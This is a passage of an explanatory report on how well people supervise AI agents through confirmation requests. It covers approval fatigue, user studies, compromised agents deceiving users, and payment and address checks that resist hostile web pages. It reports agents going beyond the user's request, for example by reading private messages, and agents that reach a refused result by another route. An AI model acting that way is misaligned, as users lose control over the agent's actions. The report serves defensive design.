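| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further. After adjustment, its advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The summary made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

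Even the best display let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and it took twice as long to read as a short description. At 33 seconds each, 20 confirmations would take a user 11 minutes, which might be longer than it takes to book the room without an agent.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The company's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

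In that experiment, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each tester's coding task. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review, because it published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests.

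Hossain's volunteers did much better, rejecting 45% of unsafe actions even with the shortest description, probably partly because unsafe actions were so common. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and they had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long session, which is closer to what an agent's user would experience.

People also find ways to stop the requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the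 request contained too little information. Some cases involved both.

Requests written for programmers are especially hard for other people to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in released products show one line containing a raw command. More informative displays usually appear for rarer decisions, such as approving a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users surely reject plans because they disagree about how to do the work, but the rejections still show that people engage with a plan.

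### Everyday tasks and misplaced trust

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. Approval ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport.

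Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because no attacker was involved and a traveller might welcome a call to confirm a flight. Reading private messages is harder to defend, but 35% of people approved it.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This should have reduced fatigue, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random, but there is little reason here to expect that user-written rules will solve the problem.

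People are even worse at noticing that the agent itself has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, and security warnings often made people trust the agent more. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

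Supervision did help people avoid some manipulative designs in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the study most like screen-reading. Its 22 participants completed half of 16 tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the rest, on imitation websites with designs such as boxes already ticked to share data. People avoided the pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time when supervising Operator, compared with 33% when working alone. Part of that improvement may have come from Operator, which stopped to ask about the boxes. But supervisors concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and overlooked other parts of the page. They avoided unnecessary account registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40% when working alone. Each of these percentages comes from only about a dozen people.

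### Asking less often

Users become less attentive with each request, so one remedy is to ask only about actions that matter. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a browser that asks the user only about extremely sensitive actions or ones its rules can't classify, and handles the rest automatically. With the hotel agent, the user might have to confirm the payment, but not the choice of dates or the closing of a cookie notice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects asking for confirmation before every move to a new page, because users may lack the knowledge or patience to judge each one.

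Another remedy is to predict the user's answer from earlier decisions, as Wu, Yang and colleagues' model does, but fatigue makes those decisions a poor guide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software practitioners may approve repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry, and a system that treats this as trust would ask less often and permit more. The study also raises the question of what a refusal means if the agent can reach the same result another way. A refusal has to cover the effect, such as paying this hotel, not just one click.

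Software can block some unsafe actions automatically, leaving the user's reading of a confirmation request as a last check. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor this way. It detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test and reduced one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

### Checks that do not need the agent's eyes

Security keys succeeded because users no longer had to judge whether they were on the right website. Ordinary software can make this check for an agent. The browser can compare the page's exact address with the one the user approved, whatever logo the screenshot shows. A password manager can restrict each password to the address where the user saved it and fill it in without showing it to the model. If the site uses a security key that requires a touch, the agent has to wait for the user to log in.

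An address check can confirm that the agent has returned to the website of a hotel the user booked with last year. If the user has never dealt with the hotel, there is no earlier address to compare, and a fraudulent site can have a valid address of its own.

Banks can help check who receives the money. Since 2020, British banks have been introducing a service that compares the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. This would catch an agent that typed the right hotel's name with a criminal's account number, but not one that copied both from a hostile page, because the name and number would match. To prevent that, the name has to come from the user or from a record the page can't change.

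European payment rules also tie the approval of many online payments to a specific amount and payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. When the bank shows those details in its own app, the user can see "€480" even if the agent read €280 from the screen, because neither the agent nor the hotel's page produces the bank's display. The user still has to read the details, but a spending limit enforced by the bank would stop a payment above that limit even if the user missed the discrepancy.

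Software can check these facts because each has a reliable record outside the page, in the browser's connection, the bank's account details or the user's own limit. No such record shows whether a review is honest, whether the photographs flatter the room or whether "a short walk from the station" is true. A booking site can confirm that a reviewer stayed at the hotel, which excludes some fakes, but a real guest can lie or accept payment for praise. The agent has to judge such claims from what it reads, much as a person would, so a dishonest review can still lead it to book a noisy room even if the hotel and price are correct.
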